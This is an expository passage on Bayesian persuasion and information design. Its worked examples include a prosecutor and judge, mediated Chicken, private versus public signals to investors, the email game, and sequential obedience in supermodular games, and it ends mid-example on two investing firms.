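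Suppose the state, which only the sender sees, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent wants her action to equal the state, the sender wants it to be higher by 1/20, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. She can't take exact reports at face value, because he would then add 1/20 to each one. In the most informative equilibrium, he tells her whether the state is below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, or above 7/15, and she picks the midpoint of that interval: 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15. He has no reason to lie about which interval the state is in. At a state of 2/15, for example, his ideal action is 11/60, which is halfway between 1/15 and 3/10, so he is indifferent between the two. Below 2/15 he prefers the lower action, and just above it the higher one. If he wanted her action to be higher by 1/4 or more, he couldn't credibly tell her anything.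 There is also an equilibrium in which she ignores him, however large the difference between their ideals.

The same sender would reveal everything if he could commit, because his average loss is the agent's average squared error plus (1/20)², and full disclosure removes the error. Commitment would reduce the agent's average loss from about 0.016 to 0 and the sender's from about 0.018 to 0.0025. The lack of commitment therefore hurts both of them, whereas only the prosecutor is hurt by it in the courtroom example.

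Senders can commit in several real settings. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the US Supreme Court, in *Brady v. Maryland*, held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling anyone. A customer who downloads a trial version of a program sees for herself what it can do. Schools can commit to a coarse grading policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can't commit never gains more from communicating than one who can, so if no signal helps a sender who can commit, communication won't help one who can't.

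### Partial credibility

Many institutions are only partly independent of the sender. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model one that delivers the official report with probability χ. Otherwise the sender sees the state and substitutes any message he likes. The agent can't tell which has happened.

In the courtroom, the prosecutor can substitute the message with probability 1 − χ, and he then always says "guilty". Even if the investigation is perfect, he therefore says "guilty" about a share 1 − χ of innocent defendants. The judge convicts only if that share is at most 3/7, so χ has to be at least 4/7. As long as it is, the prosecutor can make up for the interference with a stricter investigation and keep the conviction rate at 60%. At χ = 0.8, for example, the investigation should return "guilty" for 2/7 of the innocent instead of 3/7, so that the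 total share reported guilty, including substituted messages, is still 3/7. If χ is below 4/7, the conviction rate is 0.

In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, lower credibility helps the agent. A head of state wants a firm to invest in her country, whose economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, 1 if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and 0 if it is lower. If the country's central bank is fully credible, the leader commissions a vague report from it, after which the firm puts the probability at either 1/4 or 3/4. The firm then invests 1.5 on average and makes an expected profit of 1/4, the same as with no report.

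If the bank's credibility is only 2/3, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to make good news convincing. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3, an effect called "productive mistrust". Below 2/3, even a fully revealing report can't get the firm to invest 2, and the leader does no better than with no report, when the firm invests 1.

Sudden drops like these are common. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that one occurs at some prior and some level of credibility unless the sender would get her best possible outcome by revealing every state. But drops at full credibility are rare, so a small doubt about the sender's honesty usually lowers her payoff only slightly.

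### Hidden tests

A sender who can't falsify results may still run extra tests and hide the bad ones. For example, Merck delayed releasing data from trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, a case that helped motivate *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026). Two recent papers, developed independently, reach seemingly opposite conclusions about how much the option to hide bad results hurts the sender.

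Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, find that a sender can often persuade just as well without commitment. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer adopts it if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. With commitment, the seller's best test passes every good product and a third of bad ones, and the customer adopts two times in three. Suppose instead that the seller tests in private and, after each test, has an even chance of being able to run another. It can use a stricter test that passes every good product but only a fifth of bad ones each time, repeat it as often as possible until the product passes, and disclose any pass. A third of bad products eventually pass, so a customer who knows how the seller tests still adopts two times in three.

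The general theorem requires that the sender can always run at least one test and that the agent has a "punishing" response, which the sender likes no better in any state than the actions he is trying to get. The second condition always holds if the sender cares only about the agent's action. But the theorem doesn't restrict what the agent may believe after an unexpected disclosure. She could respond to proof that the product is good by deciding that it is bad, which is hard to accept as rational.

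Dai and colleagues use a stricter definition of equilibrium. In their model, the sender commits to one public test and may then run others in secret. If the agent knows how many secret tests the sender can run, he can prove he is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative ones and disclosing them all. If she is unsure, the outcome depends on whether he would gain by secretly running a perfect test after the public result and disclosing only good news.

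The prosecutor wouldn't gain from another test. He already has his conviction after a "guilty" result, and the judge is certain after an "innocent" one, so his conviction rate would stay at 60%. The head of state would gain, because when her report leaves the firm's belief at 1/4, the firm invests only 1. Proof of a good economy would raise investment to 2, and if she found proof of a bad one, she could hide it and investment would stay at 1. Dai and colleagues prove that in games like this, for some range of beliefs about how many tests the sender can run, she gets less than her commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

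The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Arieli and Stewart also consider a version in which the agent's beliefs must fit the evidence she has seen. In that version, if the sender cares only about the agent's action, the condition they need is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' test. Arieli and Stewart's result also holds under Dai and colleagues' definition of equilibrium if there is no upper limit on the number of tests.

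### A sender who doesn't know what the agent believes

The prosecutor designs the investigation so that a "guilty" result leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, which requires him to know her prior. Suppose he thinks it is 0.3, the true rate of guilt, but it is actually 0.25. A "guilty" result then raises her belief only to about 0.44, so she acquits everyone and his conviction rate falls from 60% to 0. If he had designed the investigation for a prior of 0.25, so that it returned "guilty" for a third of the innocent, she would have convicted in 53% of cases whether her prior was 0.25 or 0.3.

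Kosterina chooses such margins by having the sender prepare for the worst prior in a given set. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, narrows the set to priors that could explain how similar people have acted. A sender who faces the same problem repeatedly can also learn. According to *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), an existing algorithm estimates the prior and then adjusts the signal so that it works for every prior near the estimate. Its cumulative loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. It is still unknown whether a sender can do as well when he knows neither the agent's prior nor how badly she updates.

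The agent may also have another source of information. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) adds a witness whom the judge might call after the prosecutor has finished. Half of defendants are innocent, a quarter are guilty of a misdemeanour and a quarter of a felony. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. She gives longer sentences the more likely a felony is, reaching the maximum when a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. Suppose sentences run from 2 to 10 years.

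| The prosecutor's signal | Average sentence with no witness | Average sentence with the most damaging witness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solution: returns "innocent" for half of the innocent and "guilty" for everyone else | 7.5 years | 0 |
| Reveals every state | 3 years | 3 years |
| Reveals innocence but doesn't separate the two crimes | 5 years | 3 years |

The standard solution can fail completely because it leaves the judge's belief at exactly 2/3. If a hostile witness identifies a tiny share of the felons, everyone else looks slightly less guilty, and the judge acquits all the others. Dworczak and Pavan recommend that the sender keep only the signals with the best possible guarantee, then choose among them using his best guess about the agent. In this case he would reveal who is innocent but not which of the two crimes a guilty defendant committed.

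In the original courtroom example, which has only two states, this much caution halves the conviction rate to 30%, because the signal with the best guarantee is full disclosure. Dworczak and Pavan note that Hu and Weng (2021) found that the standard solution is robust when the sender is only slightly unsure what else the agent knows. Planning for the worst witness makes sense for a prosecutor who has no idea who might turn up, but one who only suspects that the judge has read a newspaper article can use a small safety margin.

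### An inattentive agent

The prosecutor's preferred investigation has another weakness. The judge is right 70% of the time whether or not she reads the report, so she won't read it if doing so takes any effort.

He can fix this by making the report worth reading. Suppose reading it takes her effort c, on a scale where a correct verdict is worth 1. If the investigation returns "guilty" for a share f of the innocent, the report improves her accuracy by 0.3 − 0.7f. She reads it if this gain is at least c, so the prosecutor's highest possible conviction rate is 0.6 − c. If c is 0.1, he has to cut false "guilty" results to 2/7 of the innocent, and his conviction rate falls to 50%. If c is above 0.3, she would not read even a perfect report.

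An agent may instead read the report but give it too little weight. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* describes an agent whose final belief is a weighted average of the prior and the correct posterior. A judge who gives them equal weight needs evidence that justifies a belief of 0.7 before her own reaches 0.5. The prosecutor can then get convictions in at most 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of cases. If she gives the evidence a weight of less than 2/7, even certain proof of guilt leaves her belief below 0.5.

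### Rival senders

Courts don't usually rely on the prosecutor alone, so suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also order tests, and each side can respond to the other's results. If the judge's probability of guilt is at least 0.5 but below 1, the defence gains from a test that sometimes proves guilt and otherwise lowers that probability to just below 0.5. If it is above 0 but below 0.5, the prosecutor gains from a test that moves it to either 0 or 0.5. One side always gains from another test until the judge is certain, so she convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

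Dworczak and Pavan's review of the research on competing senders includes several results showing that competition can lead senders to reveal more. Cui and Ravindran (2020) identify conditions under which senders with directly opposed interests reveal everything. Au and Kawai (2020) study sellers who disclose information about the quality of their own products, and find that each seller approaches full disclosure as the number of sellers grows. But adding senders doesn't help the judge if they all want the same thing, because a second prosecutor who also wanted convictions would have no reason to improve on the first one's investigation.

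## Which outcomes can signals produce among several agents?

When agents' choices affect one another, an agent can learn from a signal what the others are about to do, as well as what state the world is in. Information about the others' choices can change behaviour even when everyone already knows the state. In 1974, Robert Aumann worked out which outcomes such information can produce and called them correlated equilibria. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates them with the game of Chicken.

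### A mediator for two drivers

Two drivers are heading straight at each other. Each can yield, or dare the other to.

| | Second driver yields | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First driver dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If a driver thinks the other will yield with probability p, yielding is worth 2 + 4p and daring is worth 7p, so daring is better when p is above 2/3. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and gets 14/3 on average, or about 4.67.

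Suppose a traffic light that both drivers can see picks at random which of them should yield. Each driver averages 4.5, and neither gains by ignoring the light, because yielding is the best response to a driver who dares. Once both drivers have seen the light, they play the original game with no further information, so a public signal can only select among that game's Nash equilibria and can't raise the drivers' average payoff above 4.67.

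A mediator can do better by instructing each driver in private. She picks "both yield" with probability 1/2, "only the first dares" with probability 1/4 and "only the second dares" with probability 1/4. The drivers know these odds, but each hears only their own instruction.

A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other also heard "yield" with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Yielding is then worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, and daring is worth 2/3 × 7 = 14/3. The driver is indifferent and, on the usual assumption, obeys. Each driver's average payoff is 1/2 × 6 + 1/4 × 7 + 1/4 × 2 = 5.25.

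The scheme works only if the instructions stay secret. A driver who found out that both had heard "yield" would dare.

The mediator can't raise the average any further. Let q be the probability that she tells both to yield. If she never causes a crash, the drivers' combined payoff is 12q + 9(1 − q) = 9 + 3q, so she wants q to be as large as possible. But if q is above 1/2, at least one driver who hears "yield" will think the other more than 2/3 likely to yield, and will dare. Aumann's own version gives each of the three pairs of instructions a probability of 1/3. This lowers each driver's expected payoff to 5, but a driver who hears "yield" then strictly prefers to obey, since yielding gives an expected 4 and daring gives 3.5.

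Private signals can also do harm. A malicious mediator could, with probability 1/5, tell both drivers to dare, and otherwise tell only one of them to dare, chosen by a fair coin toss. The drivers would still obey, but would average only 3.6 each.

### Obedience constraints for several agents

Let p(a, b) be the probability that the designer recommends action a to an agent and b to the others. These probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent, every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

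Σ p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the designer might recommend to the others. Dividing by the total probability of a gives the agent's expected gain from obeying once it has heard a. For a driver who hears "yield", the sum is 1/2 × (6 − 7) + 1/4 × (2 − 0) = 0.

Every Nash equilibrium meets these constraints, and so does every random choice among Nash equilibria. Other outcomes can meet them too, as in the private scheme for Chicken.

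Aumann's main theorem covers agents who start from the same prior about everything, including one another's choices. If it is common knowledge that each agent does what is best given its information, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium, whether the information came from a mediator or elsewhere. The constraints on what a designer can produce therefore also apply to gossip, habit and eavesdropping. Aumann acknowledges that the result changes if the agents start from different priors.

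### Adding an unknown state

Aumann's mediator knows nothing about the world that the drivers don't. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, let the recommendations depend on an unknown state θ as well. If ψ(θ) is the prior and σ(a, b | θ) is the probability of recommending a and b in state θ, the obedience constraint becomes

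Σ ψ(θ) × σ(a, b | θ) × [u(a, b, θ) − u(a′, b, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum now runs over states as well as the others' recommendations. A set of recommendations that meets every such constraint is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. With only one possible state it is an ordinary correlated equilibrium, and with only one agent the constraint is the one that the prosecutor faced when recommending a verdict to the judge.

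Information can produce exactly the outcomes that meet these constraints. If any information structure leads to an equilibrium, the designer can merge all the signals that lead an agent to the same action into one recommendation, as in the courtroom, and the agent will still obey. Conversely, any recommendations that meet the constraints are themselves an information structure, and obeying them is an equilibrium. There may be other equilibria, so the designer gets the outcome she wants only if the agents play the one she has in mind.

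An agent with its own information must be willing to follow the signal's recommendation whatever that information is, which adds constraints and shrinks the set of possible outcomes. The firm in the subsidy example gets 0.9 from investing in a good state and −1 from investing in an equally likely bad one. If the firm knows nothing more, a government can get it to invest in every good state and 90% of bad ones. If the firm has its own forecast, which is right 80% of the time, and the government can tailor its signal to that forecast, the share of bad states in which the firm invests falls to 38%. This figure comes from a formula that Bergemann and Morris (2016) derive in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* for the same problem with a bank regulator and a depositor. A government that couldn't see the forecast would do no better, and might do worse.

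Finding the designer's best outcome is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities σ, which are multiplied only by fixed numbers in both the obedience constraints and the designer's average payoff. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium aren't linear, because they multiply the agents' probabilities together. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris recommend first finding the set of outcomes that information can produce, then picking the best one. The set doesn't depend on what the designer wants, so designers with different aims can use the same set.

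Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design*, extend the approach to games that continue over time, where the agents' actions affect the next state. In their model, several sources send signals and each agent chooses which one to use. The designer controls one source, so she has to give agents a reason to choose her signal and to act on it. They prove that she loses nothing by considering only designs in which every agent picks her signal.

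### When private signals beat public ones

Suppose two firms are deciding whether to invest, and good and bad states are equally likely. A firm that invests alone gets 0.6 in a good state and −1 in a bad one, while a firm that doesn't invest gets 0. If the firms don't affect each other, each invests when it thinks the probability of a good state is at least 1/1.6 = 0.625.

A government that needs at least one of two firms to invest should use private signals. Suppose the state is good with probability 0.5, and a firm invests only if it believes that probability is at least 0.625. A public signal gives both firms the same belief, so they invest with probability at most 0.5/0.625, or 80%. With private signals, the government can tell both firms to invest in a good state and only one, chosen at random, to invest in a bad state. A firm told to invest then believes the state is good with probability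 2/3, which is enough for it to invest, so at least one firm always does.

The gap can be much wider with more agents. For example, a founder might need one backer and approach nine investors, each of whom will invest if they think the project is at least 50% likely to be good. The prior is 10%. With a public signal, the founder can find a backer at most 20% of the time. But the founder could commit to a scheme that privately recommends the project to all nine investors if it is good and to one at random if it is bad. Each investor who gets a recommendation then thinks the project is 50% likely to be good, so the founder always finds a backer. The scheme fails if the investors tell each other whether they got a recommendation, because a lone recommendation reveals that the project is bad.

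In these examples, the government and the founder care about which agents act together because a second investor adds nothing. A designer who only wants as many firms as possible to invest may still prefer private signals if the firms are rivals. Suppose each of the two firms loses 0.2 when both invest.

- With the best public signal, both firms invest in every good state and in 1/3 of bad ones. A firm that hears "invest" puts the probability of a good state at 3/4, and its expected payoff is 3/4 × 0.4 − 1/4 × 1.2 = 0.
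- With the best private signals, both firms invest in every good state, and each invests in 40% of bad ones, but never at the same time as the other. A firm that hears "invest" puts the probability of a good state at only 5/7, but knows that it will have no rival in a bad state. Its expected payoff is 5/7 × 0.4 − 2/7 × 1 = 0.

If the rivals never both invest in the same bad state, each loses less from investing in one, so the government can recommend investment in bad states more often. If the firms were partners, and each gained an extra 0.1 when both invested, the government would want them to invest together. The best signal would then be public, and both firms would invest in 7/9 of bad states. If neither firm affected the other, public and private signals would do equally well, with each firm investing in 60% of bad states.

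Bergemann and Morris find more generally the same pattern, that signals should be public when one agent's action makes the same action more attractive to others, and private when it makes that action less attractive. Each firm competing on quantity wants to know the level of demand, but this conflicts with its aim of producing more when its competitors produce less. For some parameters, the signals that maximise the firms' total profit give each firm its own noisy estimate of demand, with errors unrelated to the other firms' errors.

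With several agents, even a designer who shares their interests may want to hide information. Suppose each firm gains 2 whenever the other invests, and the firms don't otherwise affect each other. If the government reveals the state, both firms invest only in good states and average 0.5 × (0.6 + 2) = 1.3. If it instead uses a vaguer signal that gets each firm to invest in all good states and 60% of bad ones, a firm earns nothing on average from its own investments but gains 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 from the other's, so both do better than when the state is revealed. With a single agent, a designer who shared the agent's interests could not do better by hiding information.

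### What no signal can change

An action is strictly dominated in every state if one particular alternative pays the agent more in every state, whatever the others do. No signal can get a rational agent to take such an action. To prove it, let c be the dominated action and d the alternative, and write down the obedience constraint for an agent who hears "c":

Σ ψ(θ) × σ(c, b | θ) × [u(c, b, θ) − u(d, b, θ)] ≥ 0.

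Every term in square brackets is negative and the probabilities are nonnegative, so the sum can reach zero only if every σ(c, b | θ) is zero. The designer therefore never recommends c. Since the constraints cover every information structure, no signal produces c.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the constraint for a suspect who hears "cooperate" is −1 × p(C, C) − 3 × p(C, D) ≥ 0, where C is cooperating, D is defecting and the suspect's own action comes first. This holds only if both probabilities are zero, so no signal produces cooperation when the suspects play once, even if it correlates their choices. In Aumann's version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who defects would give each player 3 on average, but the player chosen to cooperate would defect too.

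The proof requires the same alternative to be better in every state. Suppose a bond pays 0.7, and one of two shares will pay 1 while the other pays 0. The good share always beats the bond, but an investor who thinks each share is equally likely to be the good one buys the bond, so a designer can get her to buy it by telling her nothing. The alternative can be a fixed random mix of actions. For example, ordering a retrial is worse for the judge in either state than tossing a coin between convicting and acquitting.

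One agent's dominant action can also limit how signals influence the others. In the warehouse game, suppose a customer pays Company A an extra 4 for prioritising speed. Speed is then strictly dominant for A, so B expects A to prioritise speed whatever signal B receives. B gets 5 by doing the same and 3 by optimising space, so no signal can get B to optimise space, even though B's own payoffs haven't changed.

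Speed for both companies is now the game's only correlated equilibrium. When a game has just one, and no unknown state, signals can't change its outcome at all. Some games without any dominant action are also like this. Consider a penalty kick in which the goalkeeper and the kicker each choose left or right. The goalkeeper wins if they choose the same side and the kicker wins if they don't. Write p(L, R) for the probability that the goalkeeper goes left and the kicker goes right. The goalkeeper's two constraints are p(L, L) ≥ p(L, R) and p(R, R) ≥ p(R, L). The kicker's are p(L, R) ≥ p(R, R) and p(R, L) ≥ p(L, L). Together they give

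p(L, L) ≥ p(L, R) ≥ p(R, R) ≥ p(R, L) ≥ p(L, L),

so all four probabilities are 1/4, as they would be with no signals.

With an unknown state, signals can still change behaviour, as they do for a single firm deciding whether to invest.

### How hard is it to find the best signal?

The linear program has at least one unknown for every combination of actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion combinations. Computer scientists have therefore looked for cases that an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

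Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, study agents who each choose between two actions, such as investing or not, and don't affect one another's payoffs. The sender never loses when another agent invests. An efficient algorithm finds the best private signals if the sender cares only about how many agents invest, or if each extra investor benefits the sender more when more agents already invest. If each extra investor instead benefits the sender less as more invest, an efficient algorithm can still guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible result, minus an arbitrarily small error.

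Good public signals are much harder to compute. Dughmi and Xu prove that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard, even if the sender's payoff is just the sum of a value for each agent who invests. No efficient algorithm can therefore do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With private signals, the sender can choose whom to persuade in each state and only has to satisfy each agent's own constraint. A public signal gives everyone the same belief, so the sender has to search for beliefs that persuade many different agents at once.

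Finding the best public signal is hard partly because there can be many states. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) describes a 2019 result by Xu showing that when each agent has two actions and the number of states is fixed, an efficient algorithm finds the best public signal, apart from some degenerate cases. Hardness results also concern the worst case, so a particular designer's problem may be easier than these results suggest.

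When agents affect one another, public signals can be hard to design even for two of them. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the designer wants to help one of them. It shows that getting within a small error of the best public signal is NP-hard if the running time may grow only polynomially with the game's size and the precision required. Even for a fixed small error, no polynomial-time algorithm exists if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network is true. There is a slower algorithm, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial in the game's size but slower than exponentially.

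They also study drivers who choose routes without knowing the condition of the roads. Unless P = NP, a planner can't efficiently find public signals that always keep the average journey time below 4/3 of the best possible, even when delays increase linearly with traffic. In that linear case, telling every driver the road conditions guarantees a time of at most 4/3 of the best possible. A more complex public signal therefore can't efficiently improve the guarantee across all such networks, although it may well reduce journey times on a particular network.

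In games with enough structure, theorists can find the best signals without a large computation. Smolin and Yamashita (2022) do this for symmetric games with quadratic payoffs and linear best responses. In one application, the designer does best by telling a single investor everything and the others nothing. In another, where the designer wants to polarise the players' expectations, the designer does best by fully informing half of them. Smolin and Yamashita show that when every agent's payoff depends on the same unknown value, this kind of targeted disclosure is best whatever the agents initially believe. To prove that signals are optimal, they check that a designer who could write contracts with the agents could implement the same behaviour.

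## Can signals guarantee an outcome, or only make it possible?

An agent that meets its obedience constraint is willing to follow the designer's recommendation if the others follow theirs, but it may doubt that they will. Suppose the landlord of the warehouse writes to both companies and recommends that they optimise space. Each company does best to follow the letter if it expects the other to do so. But if each expects the other to ignore the letter and prioritise speed, each does best to prioritise speed too. Both following the letters and ignoring them are therefore equilibria.

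The landlord has achieved partial implementation, which means the outcome she wants happens in at least one equilibrium. Full implementation means it happens in every equilibrium. The mediator for the two drivers also achieved only partial implementation, since the drivers could ignore her and settle on an equilibrium where the first always dares and the second always yields.

### Can talk select the better equilibrium?

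The landlord's letter may work just by drawing attention to one outcome. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who need to coordinate often do so by choosing the option each expects the other to find obvious, which he called a focal point. A letter that names one of two equilibria could make that equilibrium focal.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, make a similar case for ordinary language. In their example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and both she and her employer want her in the job that suits her. She has no reason to lie, so she can tell him her ability. But there is also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which he ignores what she says and she therefore talks at random. They accept that this is consistent with rationality, but call it absurd for people who share a language. People start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker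 would want them to believe it.

Suppose that in the warehouse, A tells B that it will optimise. A wants B to believe this whether or not it is true. If A plans to optimise, it gets 9 if B optimises too and 3 if B doesn't. If A plans to prioritise speed, it gets 6 if B optimises and 5 if B doesn't. Since A would send the message either way, B learns nothing from it.

Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In his game, two players get 9 each if both take a risky action and 7 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each player is better off if the other takes the risk, whatever they do themselves, so Aumann concluded that neither can infer what the other will do, even from an explicit agreement to take the risk.

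*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) recounts that this argument persuaded John Harsanyi, who had helped develop the theory of how to choose among equilibria, to stop considering which equilibrium has the highest payoffs and look only at risk dominance. In a game between two identical players, an action is risk-dominant if it is the best response to a player who is equally likely to choose either action. Taking the risk in Aumann's game is worthwhile only if the other player does so with probability at least 7/8, so playing safe is risk-dominant. In the warehouse the threshold is 2/5, so optimising, which leads to the higher-payoff equilibrium, is also risk-dominant.

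Farrell replied in 1988 that it matters when the sender decides. If A has already chosen speed when it writes to B, Aumann's objection is compelling. But if A writes before choosing, it has to consider how B will react. If A expects B to believe the message and optimise, A does best to optimise too, so it has a reason to keep its promise. It has no such reason if it expects B to ignore the message. Both sets of expectations are consistent, and the players can't tell from the logic of the game alone which will hold. Charness tested both orders on students and found that messages worked very well if the sender wrote before choosing and much less well if the sender chose first.

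A slight dislike of lying may also be enough to make messages credible. Charness cites a model by Hurkens (1996) in which the one player who can send costly messages before the game always gets its preferred equilibrium, however small the cost. Charness suggests that discomfort at sending a false message could have the same effect as that cost.

These replies give reasons to expect agents to play the good equilibrium, but the bad one still exists. A landlord who wants a guarantee has to find signals that remove it.

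### The email game

Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that private information can remove an equilibrium, although in his example it removes the good one. People often tell his email game as a story about two generals deciding whether to attack. The enemy is usually strong, and attacking a strong enemy is a mistake whatever the other general does. If the enemy is weak, a joint attack gains each general M, while a general who attacks alone loses L, which is larger than M. A general who doesn't attack gets 0.

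Only the first general can see the enemy. If the enemy is weak, his computer emails the second general's computer, which automatically sends a confirmation. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of going missing, and the exchange stops when one does. Each general can see how many messages his own computer has sent.

1. If the second general has received nothing, the enemy is probably strong, so he stays put.
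2. Suppose the first general has seen a weak enemy and sent one message, but has had no reply. Either his message went missing or the reply did. The first possibility is slightly more likely, because the reply could go missing only if his message had arrived. He therefore thinks that the second general has probably received nothing and will stay put. Since L is larger than M, he stays put too.
3. Suppose the second general has received one message, but nothing since he confirmed it. He thinks that his confirmation probably went missing, which would leave the first general in the position described in step 2. So he stays put as well.

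The same argument extends to any number of messages, so the generals never attack, even after fifty confirmations, when both have long known that the enemy is weak. If the weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

The result depends on one general always being a message behind the other. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) replaces the exchange with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. They can then coordinate on the risky action if messages fail rarely enough.

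### A hundred numbered letters

The landlord can use the same kind of chain to spread optimising. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a customer will pay each company an extra 5 for optimising space, and only the landlord knows whether this customer exists. She commits to the following rule for sending numbered letters:

- If the customer exists, both companies get the number 1.
- If not, she picks one of the 99 pairs of neighbouring numbers from (1, 2) to (99, 100), each with equal probability. She then tosses a coin to decide which company gets the lower number.

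Both companies know the rule, but each sees only its own number.

The probability that the customer exists and a company gets the number 1 is 0.01. The probability that there is no customer and the company gets the number 1 is 0.99 × 1/99 × 1/2 = 0.005. A company that gets this number therefore believes that the customer exists with probability 2/3. It optimises, because even if it were sure that its neighbour would prioritise speed, it would expect 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 3 ≈ 6.3 from optimising and 5 from prioritising speed.

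A company with the number 2 knows there is no customer, but thinks its neighbour is equally likely to have 1 or 3. A neighbour with 1 will optimise, so the neighbour optimises with probability at least 1/2. This is above the threshold of 2/5, so the company optimises. A company with the number 3 thinks its neighbour is equally likely to have 2 or 4, and optimises for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to each number up to 100, whose holder knows its neighbour has 99.

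Both companies therefore optimise in every equilibrium, which is full implementation. The landlord achieves this without lying or paying anything. In 98% of cases, both companies know that there is no customer and that their payoffs are the ones in the original table.

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the letters. If every letter just said "optimise", the companies would learn nothing from it, the possible customer would add only 0.05 to the expected value of optimising, and both companies prioritising speed would again be an equilibrium. A designer who needs only partial implementation can merge all the signals that lead to the same action, but here that would destroy the guarantee. *What it is to Obey* (2026) proves more generally that, in games with an unknown state, a designer can always limit herself to recommendations that agents are willing to obey if and only if she assumes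 that they will play her preferred equilibrium. In games without an unknown state, the limit is also harmless to a designer who expects the worst equilibrium.

### Sequential obedience

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, work out when such a scheme exists. In a binary-action game, each agent has two actions, low and high. The game is supermodular if an agent's gain from choosing high instead of low never shrinks when more of the others choose high. The warehouse game is supermodular, with optimising as the high action, because a company's gain from optimising rises from −2 if its neighbour prioritises speed to 3 if its neighbour optimises.

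Such games always have a smallest equilibrium, in which agents choose high least often. One can find it by starting with everyone choosing low and letting agents switch to high only when that is their best response to those who have already switched. A designer who wants agents to choose high, and who fears they will play the worst equilibrium, needs signals that make even this one acceptable.

Imagine that the designer asks agents to switch one at a time, in a random order that may depend on the state. She can leave some agents out. The agents know the odds of each order but not their own place in it. Sequential obedience requires that each agent is willing to switch even if it expects only the agents before it to choose high. Let ν(γ, θ) be the probability that the state is θ and the order is γ, and let dᵢ(γ, θ) be agent i's gain from choosing high when only the agents before it do. Then,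 for every agent i,

Σ ν(γ, θ) × dᵢ(γ, θ) ≥ 0,

where the sum covers all states and all the orders that include i. Under ordinary obedience, an agent can count on everyone whom the designer tells to choose high. Under sequential obedience, it can't count on anyone who comes later.

If each company in the warehouse is equally likely to come first, its average gain is 1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × 3 = 1/2, so the condition holds. In Aumann's game, a player who takes the risk loses 7 if the other plays safe and gains 1 if the other also takes the risk, so whoever comes first loses 7 and whoever comes second gains 1. Their payoff changes add up to −6 in either order, so at least one player must lose on average and the condition fails. For two identical players with known payoffs, the condition holds when the high action is risk-dominant or on the borderline of being so.

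The main theorem assumes that in at least one state, however unlikely, choosing high is strictly dominant for everyone. In the warehouse, the customer provides such a state. Under this assumption, signals can produce an outcome, or come arbitrarily close to it, in the smallest equilibrium if and only if the outcome satisfies both ordinary and sequential obedience. Every other equilibrium has at least as much of the high action, so the designer has a guaranteed minimum.

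This falls short of full implementation because agents might choose high more often than the designer planned. Morris and colleagues show in a supplement that she can rule this out if a mirror-image condition also holds for agents who start at high and switch to low. But a designer who always welcomes more of the high action can require full implementation without doing any worse.

### The price of a guarantee

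Morris and colleagues use an example of two firms deciding whether to invest to illustrate what a designer gives up to guarantee an outcome. Investing costs the first firm 7 and the second firm 8. Each firm that invests gets back 9 if the state is good, which has a probability of one half, plus 3 if the other firm also invests. The designer wants as many firms as possible to invest.

If the firms play her preferred equilibrium, she can get the first firm to always invest and the second to invest in every good state and 80% of bad ones, so 1.9 firms invest on average. But the same signals also allow an equilibrium in which neither firm ever invests.

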